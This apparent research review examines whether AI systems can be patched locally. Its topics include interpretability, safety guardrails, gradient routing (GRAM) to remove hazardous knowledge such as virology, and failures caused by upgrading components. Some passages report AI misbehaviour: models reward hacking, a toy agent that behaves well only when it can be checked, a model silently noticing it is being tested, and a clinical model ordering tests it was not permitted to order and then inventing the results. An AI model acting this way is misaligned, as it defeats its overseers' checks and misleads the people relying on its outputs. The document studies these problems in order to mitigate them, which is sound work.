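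The division is therefore between characters, not between subjects such as code and medicine. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning on different narrow tasks changes overlapping parts of the weights. It also describes two earlier attempts to penalise misaligned features during training. Both failed, one of them because the model came to represent the same trait in other directions. The paper's own method removed the relevant directions, and the fault did not return when training continued. In an ordinary network, a function may not stay in one place unless the developers force it to.

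A fault may also have no single location that engineers can isolate. MEMIT changes five layers, and Anand tested how much each change contributed to the model's poorer judgement of documents. Any one change had almost no effect alone, so an engineer who tested each one by itself would have found no fault. Yet removing any one of the five changes undid about half of the damage.

The experts in a standard mixture-of-experts network don't correspond to subjects, though they may seem like ready-made parts. An engineer who retrained one expert to correct a medical error might also change how the network closes brackets.

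In 2025 OpenAI researchers tried to make the connections between neurons readable by training small language models with nearly all of the weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a piece of text in a program, they could remove all but the few connections the task required and follow those. An auditor could check such a circuit almost like code. However, making the networks sparser reduced their capability, and the researchers struggled to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while large language models have many billions.

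The companies that invested most in interpreting neural networks have lowered their ambitions. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim to fully understand models by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) announced that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, because a complete account had proved difficult and other needs had become urgent. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading that reasoning. Anthropic also needs to investigate why its models have misbehaved, including in cyberattacks on real systems. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and wrote that most existing techniques work poorly on large models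 that act over long periods.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the newer tools, which translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. The researchers trained one copy of a model to describe a pattern of activity in words and another to reconstruct the pattern from the description alone. The more accurate the reconstruction, the more information the description contains about the pattern. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool showed cases in which the model had registered that it was being tested without saying so. However, the training does not directly reward true descriptions, and the researchers checked their findings by other methods. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now bases some of its working monitors on such tools but does not consider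 them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

Partial inspection can still help an auditor. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, even though the model still gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. The researchers acknowledged that this was a fairly easy case, because they already knew which fault they were looking for and could compare the model before and after brief training. Finding an unknown fault would be harder in a model with no fault-free version to compare it with.

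### A guardrail is already a module

External guardrails, such as classifiers, are full modules because they process only what crosses their interface and engineers can replace them without retraining the model. Developers of monolithic models therefore already use modular design for the part of the system they most want to control.

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, argue that robots controlled by large models need a separate safety module. They reason that training can make a robot's usual behaviour safer but leaves nothing to stop a bad decision from reaching the motors. They propose a guardrail that every command must pass and that shares no training or weights with the model. One part monitors the robot's perception, plans and movements for signs of danger. A "decision gate" then rejects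 plans that make no sense in context, such as putting a soft toy on a hot stove, and an "action gate" adjusts movements to prevent collisions. Engineers could test and update each part separately, and an outside auditor could examine the guardrail without understanding the model. Waymo's cars similarly have a separate layer that checks what the learned driving system proposes.

The gates need to share some information to work well. In one of the paper's examples, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children would stop the robot while it was still holding the pan. If the monitor instead passed on the child's position and the extra danger from heat, the action gate could keep the pan a metre away from the child instead of the usual 30 centimetres and let the robot put it down somewhere safer. Sharing this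 information widens the interface between the parts and ties them more closely together, a drawback that Stevens and colleagues' account of coupling would predict.

Kim and colleagues support their case with arguments and examples, not measurements, so their evidence is too weak to justify the word "necessary". They also admit two practical problems. A guardrail that can judge whether a plan is sensible probably needs a large model of its own, and different companies often train their models on much of the same data, so the guardrail may make the same mistake as the model it checks. Large models also take time to run, so the action gate might have to slow the robot down as a precaution until the decision gate finishes.

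These problems are smaller when the rule is exact. The payment assistant's list of approved accounts would work just as well between a monolithic network and the bank. Dividing the network into a reader and a planner would not make the list more reliable, but it would help with errors the list doesn't catch, such as a payment of €1.25 to an approved supplier who is owed €1,250.

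## Can knowledge be confined to removable parts of one network?

Guardrails leave hazardous knowledge in a model's weights, and ordinary training does not confine it to one region that developers could delete. Since 2024, researchers have tried to create such a region with gradient routing, which controls which weights each piece of training data can update.

### Routing the error signal

Gradient routing multiplies each weight's usual training adjustment by a mask, *m*:

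*w* ← *w* − η · *m* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

The mask depends on both the weight and the text. A weight learns as usual where *m* is 1 and stays unchanged where *m* is 0. On virology text, developers might set *m* to 1 for the weights of a small group of reserved neurons (the units that make up a layer) and to 0 for all other weights. The whole network still helps predict the text, so the reserved neurons can use its general knowledge of English and biology and need to learn only what is specific to viruses.

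Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024). For unlearning, they added spare neurons to some layers, routed the unwanted material to them during training, and deleted those neurons afterwards. In their largest test, on a model with 0.7 billion weights, they routed just 20 words and word fragments, including "virus", "vaccine" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers.

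Deleting the reserved neurons raised the model's prediction error by 1.69 on biology text related to weapons, but by 1.94 on ordinary educational web pages, so the rest of the network had come to rely on those neurons. Brief further training on web pages repaired most of the damage. The researchers then retrained the model on two of the biology documents, as an attacker might. Its error on the biology text was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion, while its error on the web pages was only 0.03 higher. Some virology had evidently collected in the reserved neurons, though the model needed the further training to be usable without them.

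### Masking the weights themselves

Cloud and colleagues had blocked the error signal partway back through the network, which also distorted what earlier layers learned. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instead calculated the normal adjustment for every weight, then cancelled it for the weights that were not supposed to learn, as in the formula above. They called this selective gradient masking. On some of the text they knew to be harmless, they also switched off the reserved weights so that the rest of the network learned to work without them.

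Shilov and colleagues tested the masking method by trying to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia. The usual alternative is data filtering, which removes unwanted texts before training. They tried a weak filter, which removed only articles classified as biology, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. Once its removable part was deleted, the masked model predicted biology articles worse than either filtered model did. It also kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered model. However, it did worse on general subjects, by about as much as if it had been trained with 5 per cent less compute.

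The researchers then tried to teach each model biology again and counted how many training steps each one took to match a model that had never lost it.

| How biology was removed | Steps to relearn it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (a method called RMU) | 50 |
| Weak filter | 325 |
| Strict filter | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 |

The masked model resisted relearning biology partly because it was slightly worse at everything. Compared with a weakly filtered model with equal general knowledge, it relearned biology faster at first and then at the same rate, which suggests that some of the knowledge was still there and easy to recover.

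Even before the deletion, the masked model was poor at biology, about as good as a standard model trained with 85 per cent less compute. A company therefore could not have offered the full version to approved biologists. Looser masks reduced the compute gap to 30 per cent but made the removal less complete.

### One training step in GRAM

Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM) is designed to make both versions useful. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues developed it at the company AE Studio, in collaboration with Anthropic, and describe it in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). Each layer of a language model contains a large block of neurons. GRAM adds a small block beside it for each sensitive subject. The small blocks for one subject, across all the layers, form that subject's module, and the rest of the network is the core.

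In the main experiment there were four modules, and each batch of text carried a label that determined what happened in that step.

| Part of the network | Batch of general text | Batch of virology text |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Active, and learns | Active, and learns about half the time |
| Virology module | Usually off | Active, and always learns |
| Other three modules | Usually off | Off |

The modules are usually off during general batches, but in one out of five, the training program switches on one of the four modules at random and trains it along with the core. Otherwise, the core would never be trained on general text with a module on, and its predictions would be worse whenever a customer had one switched on.

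After training, developers delete the virology module for most customers but keep it for some, such as a vetted vaccine laboratory. The core and the other modules stay the same.

Anthropic's summary of the work describes the core as frozen whenever the model learns from virology text, but the actual rule is looser. The difference matters to an auditor because a developer who uses GRAM in this way can claim only that deleting the module removes most of what the model gained from the virology papers, not that the core never learned from them.

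### How to measure what a model has lost

Raw prediction errors are hard to compare between subjects, so Roland and colleagues convert them into a compute ratio. They first train a standard model on all the data and record its error on each subject as training goes on. For another model *M*, the ratio on a subject is

CR = *s*(error of *M*) / *s*(final error of the standard model)

where *s* is the number of training steps the standard model needed to reach that error. If *M* predicts virology papers as well as the standard model did 60 per cent of the way through its training, its ratio is 0.6.

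This doesn't mean that *M* has 60 per cent of the knowledge. A model that has never seen a virology paper can still predict much of one, because most of the words are ordinary English or general science. The realistic target for removal is therefore the score of a filtered model, which is well above zero.

When customers need different versions, filtering requires a separate training run for each. Developers can use less compute by training one model on filtered data and then adding each sensitive subject with its own low-rank adapter (LoRA), which they can detach later. An adapter leaves a weight matrix *W* frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer uses *W* + *BA*. In the 800-million-weight model, *W* has 1,600 × 6,400 entries, about 10 million. With *B* at 1,600 × 128 and *A* at 128 × 6,400, the adapter has about 1 million.

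Roland and colleagues also compared GRAM with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that pushes a model's predictions on the unwanted text towards random guessing.

### Children's stories

The smallest experiment used a 26-million-weight model and two million computer-written children's stories, each labelled with one of 48 topics. Four topics had modules: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. The table gives average compute ratios over five versions of the model, one with no modules and four with a single module each.

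| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM came within 0.02 of filtering in every column, with one training run instead of five. For the last column, the researchers tested whether the knowledge was really gone by briefly fine-tuning each model on a small sample of the removed topics. The MaxEnt model recovered almost all of the knowledge.

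One test story opens with a boy called Samuel waking before dawn to a strange whirring outside. In GRAM's continuation with the alien module attached, he finds a small glowing alien in the yard. With the module deleted, he instead sees tiny robots working in the fields. The second version still makes sense, but its plot is not the one most stories with this opening would follow.

The separation held when the number of modules rose from 4 to 20, although removal became slightly less complete because there was less training text for each topic.

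### Four dual-use subjects

The main experiment trained a model with 800 million weights on about 16 billion tokens of web pages, computer code and scientific papers. The researchers added roughly 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. The general data included ordinary scientific papers, so the modules could not score well just by learning what a paper looks like.

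GRAM again came close to filtering on general text, on the subjects it kept and on those it removed, as did LoRA. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on about half a million tokens from each removed subject, GRAM, LoRA and filtering all resisted relearning well, but the fine-tuning reversed most of MaxEnt's unlearning. This was a modest attack, and Roland and colleagues expect that someone with much more data or computing power could partly restore the knowledge even in a filtered model.

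They then repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, increasing the training data in proportion. GRAM and LoRA followed filtering at every size. The larger the model, the further it fell behind the standard model on virology once the module was removed, and the less it recovered through fine-tuning.

That trend, though encouraging, overstates the gain in safety. The compute ratio compares each model with a standard model of its own size. Roland and colleagues point out in a blog post that, in absolute terms, the bigger models were still better at the subjects they were meant to have lost. The attack also used half a million tokens at every size, which was over 1 per cent of the virology text at 800 million weights but only about 0.2 per cent at 5 billion, so some of the extra resistance probably reflects a relatively weaker attack. The two largest sizes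 had only one training run each. At 5 billion weights, GRAM scored unexpectedly well on the virology it kept, which the researchers attribute to a change in their training procedure.

### Attaching several modules at once

GRAM worked better than LoRA when a customer needed more than one subject. With all four GRAM modules attached, the model predicted virology text as well as it did with the virology module alone, even though it had never trained that way. LoRA got worse at everything, including general text, when all four of its adapters were attached. Four modules that combine freely give 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model from one training run, whereas filtering would need 16 runs.

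The gains in Baldwin and Clark's theory depend on this kind of mixing. The team has no clear explanation for why GRAM's modules mix better. In a smaller test, adapters trained with the GRAM procedure behaved much like GRAM's usual modules, so the modules probably mix better because of how they are trained rather than how they are built.

### When half the labels are missing

All these results depend on developers knowing which texts are about virology. In practice, developers rely on keyword lists and classifiers that need little compute, which miss some of these texts. Roland and colleagues therefore removed the labels from half of the training data and trained models with 400 million weights. For filtering and LoRA, they treated unlabelled text as general text. For GRAM, they switched on every module for unlabelled text and trained all the weights on it.

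On the removed subjects, filtering and LoRA both had a compute ratio of 0.85, while GRAM's was 0.60. GRAM lost little on general text, where its ratio was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for filtering.

The proposed explanation for why a model trained on all the sensitive text forgets more than one trained on half of it is absorption, the tendency of unlabelled related data to collect in the right module. If a paper about the herpes virus has lost its label, a filter lets it through, and the whole network learns from it because no part has already been trained on the subject. In GRAM, the virology module has learned from labelled papers and is active when the unlabelled one arrives. It already predicts many of the technical terms, which leaves less error for the core to correct, and much of the remaining adjustment strengthens features the module already has. Deleting the module then also removes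 what the model learned from unlabelled papers.

Cloud and colleagues suggested this mechanism after an experiment in which they routed one word, "California", to a single number in the model's internal state. After training, the words most closely tied to that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. An older design with separate experts for each subject showed no such effect. They explained that only one expert worked at a time, so the expert for the unwanted subject could not help with unlabelled text.

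Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge leaks outside the removable weights by training a model on stories in English and Spanish, then trying to remove the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the weights reserved for Spanish, the model retained as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled amount. The leak shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. Spanish text also produced much larger adjustments in the reserved weights than English text did, even with no mask applied.

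Spanish is an easy case, though, since it shares few words with English. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, looked for the same pattern of adjustments in small models trained by trial and error and did not find a strong one. The online essay *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* acknowledges that the module must also be big enough to hold the knowledge. One commenter on the essay expected the error signal to pass back through the reserved weights and train earlier layers on the same material. The Spanish experiment would have counted that as leakage, and it found little leakage, but its model was very small.

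The pattern of missing labels could matter more than their number. In the GRAM experiment, labels were missing at random, so the labelled papers resembled the unlabelled ones. A real classifier tends to miss the same kinds of text, such as hazardous advice in informal language, and a module trained only on journal articles might absorb less of that material. Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, which used a real classifier's labels, suggests that some benefit remains.

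### Is GRAM better than an adapter?

When labels are complete and each customer gets only one subject, developers have little reason, on this evidence, to prefer GRAM to adapters on a filtered model. Adapters have an advantage for auditing, because the developer can show that the base model was never trained on the labelled virology papers. The base also stays frozen, so an engineer can retrain one adapter without changing the base or the other adapters. Roland and colleagues caution that their test favoured adapters, which may lack the capacity for a subject with far more text. The case for GRAM depends on how well it handles combined modules and missing labels, and the team calls for further study of both.

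Neither method has been through the later stages of building a product. The experiments measured how well models predict the next token, but a model might predict virology papers badly and still help with a dangerous task, or predict them well and be no help. Nobody has yet worked out how to give a GRAM model instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. That training could strengthen or weaken the separation. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and says it may never do so.

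Some knowledge may also be impossible to separate. The skills needed to design a vaccine overlap with those needed to design a biological weapon, and both depend on ordinary cell biology. GRAM's labels applied to whole collections of documents, so the core presumably learned whatever its educational web pages contained about viruses.

A user could also supply the missing knowledge in a prompt. When Roland and colleagues posted their work on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether removal would remain useful once models could work out or look up what they lacked. Someone replied that it would, because a company that runs its own model can watch for users feeding it large amounts of virology. The company can't do this when people download a model's weights and run it themselves.

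The larger gap for patching is that all these experiments only delete knowledge, without trying to correct it. If a payment network had a module for German invoices, deleting it would stop the network from misreading "1.250" as one and a quarter, but would also make it worse at German invoices in general. An engineer could instead freeze the core and retrain that module on correct examples. This may well work, but the studies did not test whether the effects of such a repair would stay confined to German invoices.

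### Removing a topic and correcting a disposition

Unlike virology, dishonesty has no vocabulary, journals or body of text that people can label. A model can lie about an invoice, a medical test or its own work, and it uses the same knowledge to lie as to tell the truth. The experiments on emergent misalignment also indicate that dispositions extend across subjects, so a module for each subject would not isolate them.

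The early evidence on behaviour comes from a toy world built by Cloud and colleagues. An agent moved around a grid of 25 squares and was meant to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. The researchers could check which one it had reached in only some of the games, and the agent could tell which squares they could check. Its network had two small experts, one for the diamond and one for the ghost, and a gate that mixed their outputs. After a checked game, only the gate and the expert for whichever object the agent had reached learned from it. After an unchecked game, the whole network learned normally.

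After training, the researchers used only the diamond expert. With 5 per cent of squares open to checking, the agent did about as well as agents trained by ordinary rewards with six times as much checking. The ordinary agents had learned to avoid ghosts when someone could check and to visit nearby ones when nobody could. But the network was tiny, and a program can unmistakably identify when an agent reaches a ghost.

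Ward and colleagues brought the idea to language models in 2026 to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. They added two adapters to an existing model, one of them removable, and used an imperfect detector to flag cheating. Only the removable adapter learned from flagged attempts, while both learned from the rest. At the end, the researchers deleted the removable adapter.

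In an arithmetic task, a model with 8 billion weights cheated in up to 38 per cent of attempts before the deletion and almost never afterwards. The share of problems it solved honestly was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training. Penalising the flagged attempts, the more usual remedy, left a model that still cheated about a quarter of the time in ways the detector missed.

A larger model learned to write software from recorded attempts, half of which involved cheating. When the researchers told it to cheat on 99 new tasks, it never did, while a model trained only on the honest recordings cheated on about 30 per cent of them. Without that instruction, models trained with most methods cheated little, and routing had no clear advantage. Each method had only one training run.

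This is better evidence that developers can confine a behaviour than the grid world was. However, the method often somewhat reduced performance on the intended task, partly because useful skills can end up in the adapter that developers delete. It also fails if the detected cheating has too little in common with the undetected cheating.

Dishonesty would be harder to confine to a removable part, because developers would need a detector that recognises at least some lies across many subjects, and the model would have to keep its understanding of deception after losing the tendency to deceive. For example, a payment assistant that no longer understood how people lie would be easier to fool with a forged invoice.

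## Does fixing one component fix a system of several models?

A system built from several models has boundaries between its components without any special training. An engineer can retrain the payment assistant's reader without changing the planner's weights. However, the planner may have adapted to the old reader's mistakes, in which case a more accurate reader can lead to worse payments.

### Why learned components depend on one another

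*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google (2015), calls this problem entanglement and sums it up as "changing anything changes everything". Its simplest case is a single model with several inputs. Suppose a model judges whether a bill is fraudulent from its amount, the supplier's age and the time of day. If the company changes how it measures one of these and retrains the model, the weights on the other two will probably change too.

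"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" argues that strict boundaries are hard to enforce because developers use machine learning precisely when they cannot write down the behaviour they want. In Parnas's index program, any version of the Line Storage module that returned the right characters was correct. Nobody can write such a complete specification for a model that reads invoices. Requiring it to output a four-field record fixes the form of its output but not which invoices it misreads, and a planner trained on those records learns from the misreadings too.

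Suppose the record also included the reader's confidence, and bills marked 95 per cent were read correctly only 80 per cent of the time. A planner trained on these records would learn to send such bills to a person. If an engineer then corrected the scores so that bills marked 95 per cent were right 95 per cent of the time, the planner would keep sending correctly read bills to staff until someone retrained it. Sculley and colleagues warned about silent corrections of this kind.

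They described two habits that make the problem worse. One is the correction cascade, in which a team leaves a faulty model alone and trains a second one to correct its output. Any later improvement to the first model can make the second model's corrections wrong, and after several layers, improving any one component may harm the whole system. The other habit is using a model's output without telling its owners. If the expenses team has quietly built a tool on the reader's logs, the engineer who patches the reader won't know to test that tool.

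Access controls help with undeclared users. Teams can also keep a frozen copy of a component's output until they have tested the new version, but when the new version is a safety patch, this keeps the known fault in use for longer.

Sculley and colleagues wrote from experience and did not measure any of these effects. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 60 later studies and still treats the Sculley paper as the field's foundation, but notes that it was a conceptual essay.

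### The self-defeating improvement

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fixes That Fail* that retraining the planner after every change to the reader doesn't always work. They treated a system as a loop-free graph of models and measured each model's error, ℓ, on its own fixed test.

An engineer replaces an upstream model *v* with a version *v*′ that does at least as well on its own test, then retrains every model that depends on it. The change is a self-defeating improvement if one of those models, *w*, still ends up worse in its retrained version *w*′:

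ℓ(*v*′) ≤ ℓ(*v*), but ℓ(*w*′) > ℓ(*w*)

They assumed that engineers train the models separately, as they often must. A cloud provider may own one of the models, some models need retraining every few hours and others once a year, and thousands of others can depend on a popular upstream model.

To explain how retraining can fail, Wu and colleagues compared the downstream model with the best one anyone could build for its task, and split the difference in error into three parts:

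- *Upstream error* arises when the upstream output is a poor basis for the downstream task. A model may get better at telling cats from dogs by treating all dogs alike, which makes its output useless for identifying breeds.
- *Approximation error* arises when the information is there but the chosen kind of downstream model cannot use it.
- *Estimation error* arises when that kind of model could use the information but has too little training data, or too poor a training procedure, to learn how.

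Write *w*\* for the best possible downstream model, *w*† for the best one that works from the upstream output, and *w*ₕ for the best of the chosen kind. Then

ℓ(*w*) − ℓ(*w*\*) = [ℓ(*w*†) − ℓ(*w*\*)] + [ℓ(*w*ₕ) − ℓ(*w*†)] + [ℓ(*w*) − ℓ(*w*ₕ)]

with the three parts in the same order as the list. The equation always holds, because the middle terms cancel. Its use is in choosing a remedy. More training data reduces estimation error and a more flexible downstream model reduces approximation error, but neither reduces upstream error, so the engineer would have to change the upstream model again.

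One of their examples uses points on a flat surface. The upstream model estimates where each point lies, and the downstream model has to separate the red points from the green ones with a straight line. The old upstream model misplaces many points, but its errors happen to make the colours easier to separate with a straight line. The new one places the points closer to their true positions, where the boundary between the colours is more curved. The downstream model then makes more mistakes, however much data it has. In a related example, the downstream model can draw curves, but the new boundary is more complicated and the model has only six labelled points to learn it from.

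Having two upstream models also introduces *compatibility error*, because the best version of each depends on the other. Suppose the payment assistant has two readers, and a person checks every bill on which they disagree. Out of 1,000 bills, the first reader gets 40 German ones wrong and the second gets 20 handwritten ones wrong. They disagree on all 60, so staff catch every mistake. An engineer then replaces the first reader with one that makes half as many mistakes, but they are the same 20 mistakes the second reader makes. The two readers now always agree, so 20 wrong payments go out. Retraining the planner wouldn't help, because nothing in the two records would distinguish those bills from the rest.

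### Better distances, worse detection

Wu and colleagues also produced the effect in a realistic driving system. A first model compares the pictures from two cameras mounted side by side and estimates, for each point, how far it has shifted between them. The shift, called disparity, gives the distance:

distance = *C* / disparity

where *C* depends on the cameras. Two further models use the distances to detect cars and pedestrians.

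The old disparity model was trained to minimise errors in distance, and the new one to minimise errors in disparity, which was also what its test measured. The same disparity error produces a larger distance error for objects farther away. If *C* is 400, an object 10 metres away shifts by 40 pixels and one 50 metres away shifts by 8. A one-pixel error changes the estimated distance of the near object by about a quarter of a metre and that of the far one by more than five metres. The old model had therefore learned to be more accurate on distant objects.

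The new model reduced the average error on its own test from 1.28 to 1.21. Wu and colleagues then retrained two kinds of detector on the new model's output and scored them by average precision. This score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms.

| Detector | Old disparity model | New disparity model | Perfect disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 | 68.1 |
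| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 | 55.5 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 | 55.2 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 | 62.2 |

Car detection got slightly worse with both detectors, probably because of upstream error. The new model's error fell from 1.32 to 1.21 within 20 metres but rose from 1.12 to 1.20 beyond 40 metres, and most of the cars were far away.

The pedestrian result needs another explanation, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new disparities were better, yet one detector still lost almost seven points. Wu and colleagues had trained it on pedestrians at every distance, and they suspected that the noisier distant ones made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they trained it only on nearby pedestrians, it scored 34.2 with the new disparity model and 30.5 with the old one, but the original system had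 scored 34.4. With the same changes, Frustum PointNet rose from 43.0 in the original system to 46.1.

This is one system tested on one dataset, and the losses in car detection are only about a point. The last column of the table shows that much better disparities would greatly improve every detector. The main risk for an engineer is a modest improvement on a test that measures something slightly different from what the next model needs.

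### What happens when developers upgrade a language model?

In systems built on language models, developers usually replace one model with another and leave the surrounding prompts and code as they are. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that this can improve the system, make it worse or have no effect.

*AstaBench* (2025) tested AI agents on scientific research tasks. Replacing o3 with the newer GPT-5 raised a simple general-purpose agent's scores by up to 5 percentage points on most of the benchmarks and by 13 to 25 on four others. But most of the AstaBench team's own specialised agents, including those for answering questions about the scientific literature, writing code and analysing data, did worse with GPT-5 than with older models. This may be because OpenAI had tuned GPT-5 for the common loop of reasoning, using a tool and looking at the result, which made it less adaptable to other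 arrangements.

A system can also perform poorly when every part is the best available. Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, used the records of 2,400 hospital patients with abdominal pain. They divided diagnosis into ordering tests, interpreting the results and naming the disease, and tested eight models on each task. They then combined the top model for each task into one system and compared it with 25 other combinations on 1,190 patients. The system built from the top models diagnosed 67.7 per cent of these patients correctly, and only two other combinations did worse. The best combination reached 77.4 per cent.

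In about 7 per cent of cases, the test-ordering model stopped before it had the information needed for a diagnosis. The diagnosing model, which had no permission to order tests, tried to order them in 14 per cent of cases and then made up the results. The best combination made up results in 0.4 per cent of cases.

Bedi and colleagues attribute the failure to poor compatibility between models from different companies. The way they chose the components probably contributed. They picked the test-ordering model because it covered many recommended kinds of test with few orders, but that measure had almost no correlation with correct diagnosis across their systems. They picked the diagnosing model for its accuracy when it could order its own tests. In Wu and colleagues' terms, the upstream evaluation measured the wrong thing, and nobody had evaluated the downstream model on the input it would get.

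An improvement to one component can also have little effect on the final output. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Installing a better model for finding relevant passages and trying another for ranking them improved the passages but barely improved the answers, because the small model that wrote the answers made poor use of what it received.

On the other side, there is good evidence that improving one module can improve the whole system. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* found that this often happens when the other modules are held fixed, and that choosing a model for each module raised accuracy by 5 to 70 per cent over using one model throughout. In one test, the first module had to find an arithmetic problem in a long table and the second had to solve it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always found the right problem but treated 10.9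 as less than 10.11. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved the problems correctly but often picked the wrong one. The system made no mistakes when Claude found the problem and Gemini solved it.

The theory behind the method holds only if the ranking of models for one module stays the same whatever models fill the others, and a better model in one module never harms another. The paper acknowledges that these conditions don't always hold. They are easy to meet when the first module passes on a single sum, which is either right or wrong. They are harder to meet in the doctors' task, because test results that are good enough for one doctor to make a diagnosis may not be good enough for another.

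### Averages hide the cases that get worse

An upgrade that helps on average can still cause negative flips, which are cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge whether a document answers a search query. With one prompt, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7 per cent of the judgements the older model had got right. Moving back would have lost 21.8 per cent of those the newer model got right, so the upgrade was worthwhile overall, but anyone who relied on the lost judgements would have seen new errors.

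*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) links such losses to missing specifications. It tested how well successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 met a range of requirements, both stated in the prompt and unstated. Performance fell in 22.9 per cent of cases, and large falls were almost twice as common for unstated requirements. One small update made GPT-4o 48 per cent less likely to produce skimmable answers, which the older version had produced without being asked. A developer whose next component relied on skimmable answers would have had no reason to write that requirement down until the model stopped meeting it.

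Engineers would save a lot of testing if they could predict which cases a model will start getting wrong after an update. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no signal that predicted this reliably across different kinds of task.

### Measuring how far a change spreads

In *QUIVER*, Nilayam and Nayak (2026) proposed a way to measure how strongly each component reacts to changes in the others. They run a system several times on the same question, log each component's output, and compare the runs. The distance measure depends on the type of output. Two categories are 0 apart if they match and 1 if they don't. Two sets of 20 documents with 15 in common are 0.4 apart, because 10 of the 25 documents appear in only one set. For text, they use a model that compares meanings.

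The sensitivity of component *j* to component *i* is the average ratio of the two distances:

σᵢⱼ = average of (*d*ⱼ / *d*ᵢ)

Differences grow as they pass from *i* to *j* if σ is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. The values along a chain can be multiplied to estimate its overall sensitivity. In one system, two steps had sensitivities of 0.857 and 1.069, which predicts 0.916 for both together. The measured value was 0.879.

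Some differences also change the steps the system takes to answer a question, for example by making it skip a search or repeat a loop. Nilayam and Nayak count these differences separately and look for the smallest change in a component's output that changes the steps.

They tested two commercial assistants and a public question-answering program.

| System | A link where differences grew | A link where differences faded | Repeat runs that took different paths |
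|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant with a planning loop | Query rewriter to search, 1.13 | Search to answer writer, 0.31 | 12.9% |
| Assistant with two planners | Fast planner to document ranker, 9.02 | Document ranker to answer writer, 0.34 | 25.1% |
| Question-answering chain | First query to second query, 3.23 | Retrieved documents to answer, 0.28 | 0% |

The chain has no branches, so its path could not vary. The paths in the two assistants varied even though the researchers asked the same question and set the models to be as repeatable as possible.

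The averages hide a lot of variation. Between the query rewriter and the search, most differences shrank, but a minority grew as much as sevenfold, often because a single changed word brought in different documents. Changing the rewriter's prompt raised the share of runs that took a different path from 12.9 to 37.5 per cent. In some of these runs, the planner's output changed by only about 0.01, but the change was in a category that determined the system's next step. Similarly, the payment assistant's planner could write two almost identical orders, one marked "pay" and the other "hold".

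Measurements of the assistant with two planners showed that the document ranker varied more than any other component, but that this variation had little effect on the answer writer. The developers made an unusual repair by removing the ranker, and the answers became better and more consistent. The ranker would probably have passed a test on its own.

QUIVER also offers a rule for deciding what to retest. Each link gets a "drift budget", the amount the upstream output can change before the downstream component is likely to vary more than it normally does. After a patch, engineers measure the change on a sample of questions and retest a downstream component only if the change exceeds its link's budget. Some links had a budget of zero, and others tolerated every change the researchers observed.

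This rule alone is not enough for safety patches. It is based on how much outputs differ, not on whether they are right, so a tiny change that turns "hold" into "pay" could fall within the budget. Nilayam and Nayak also warn that the measurements apply only near the system's current state and need repeating after a large change, such as a new model.

### When does a local patch hold?

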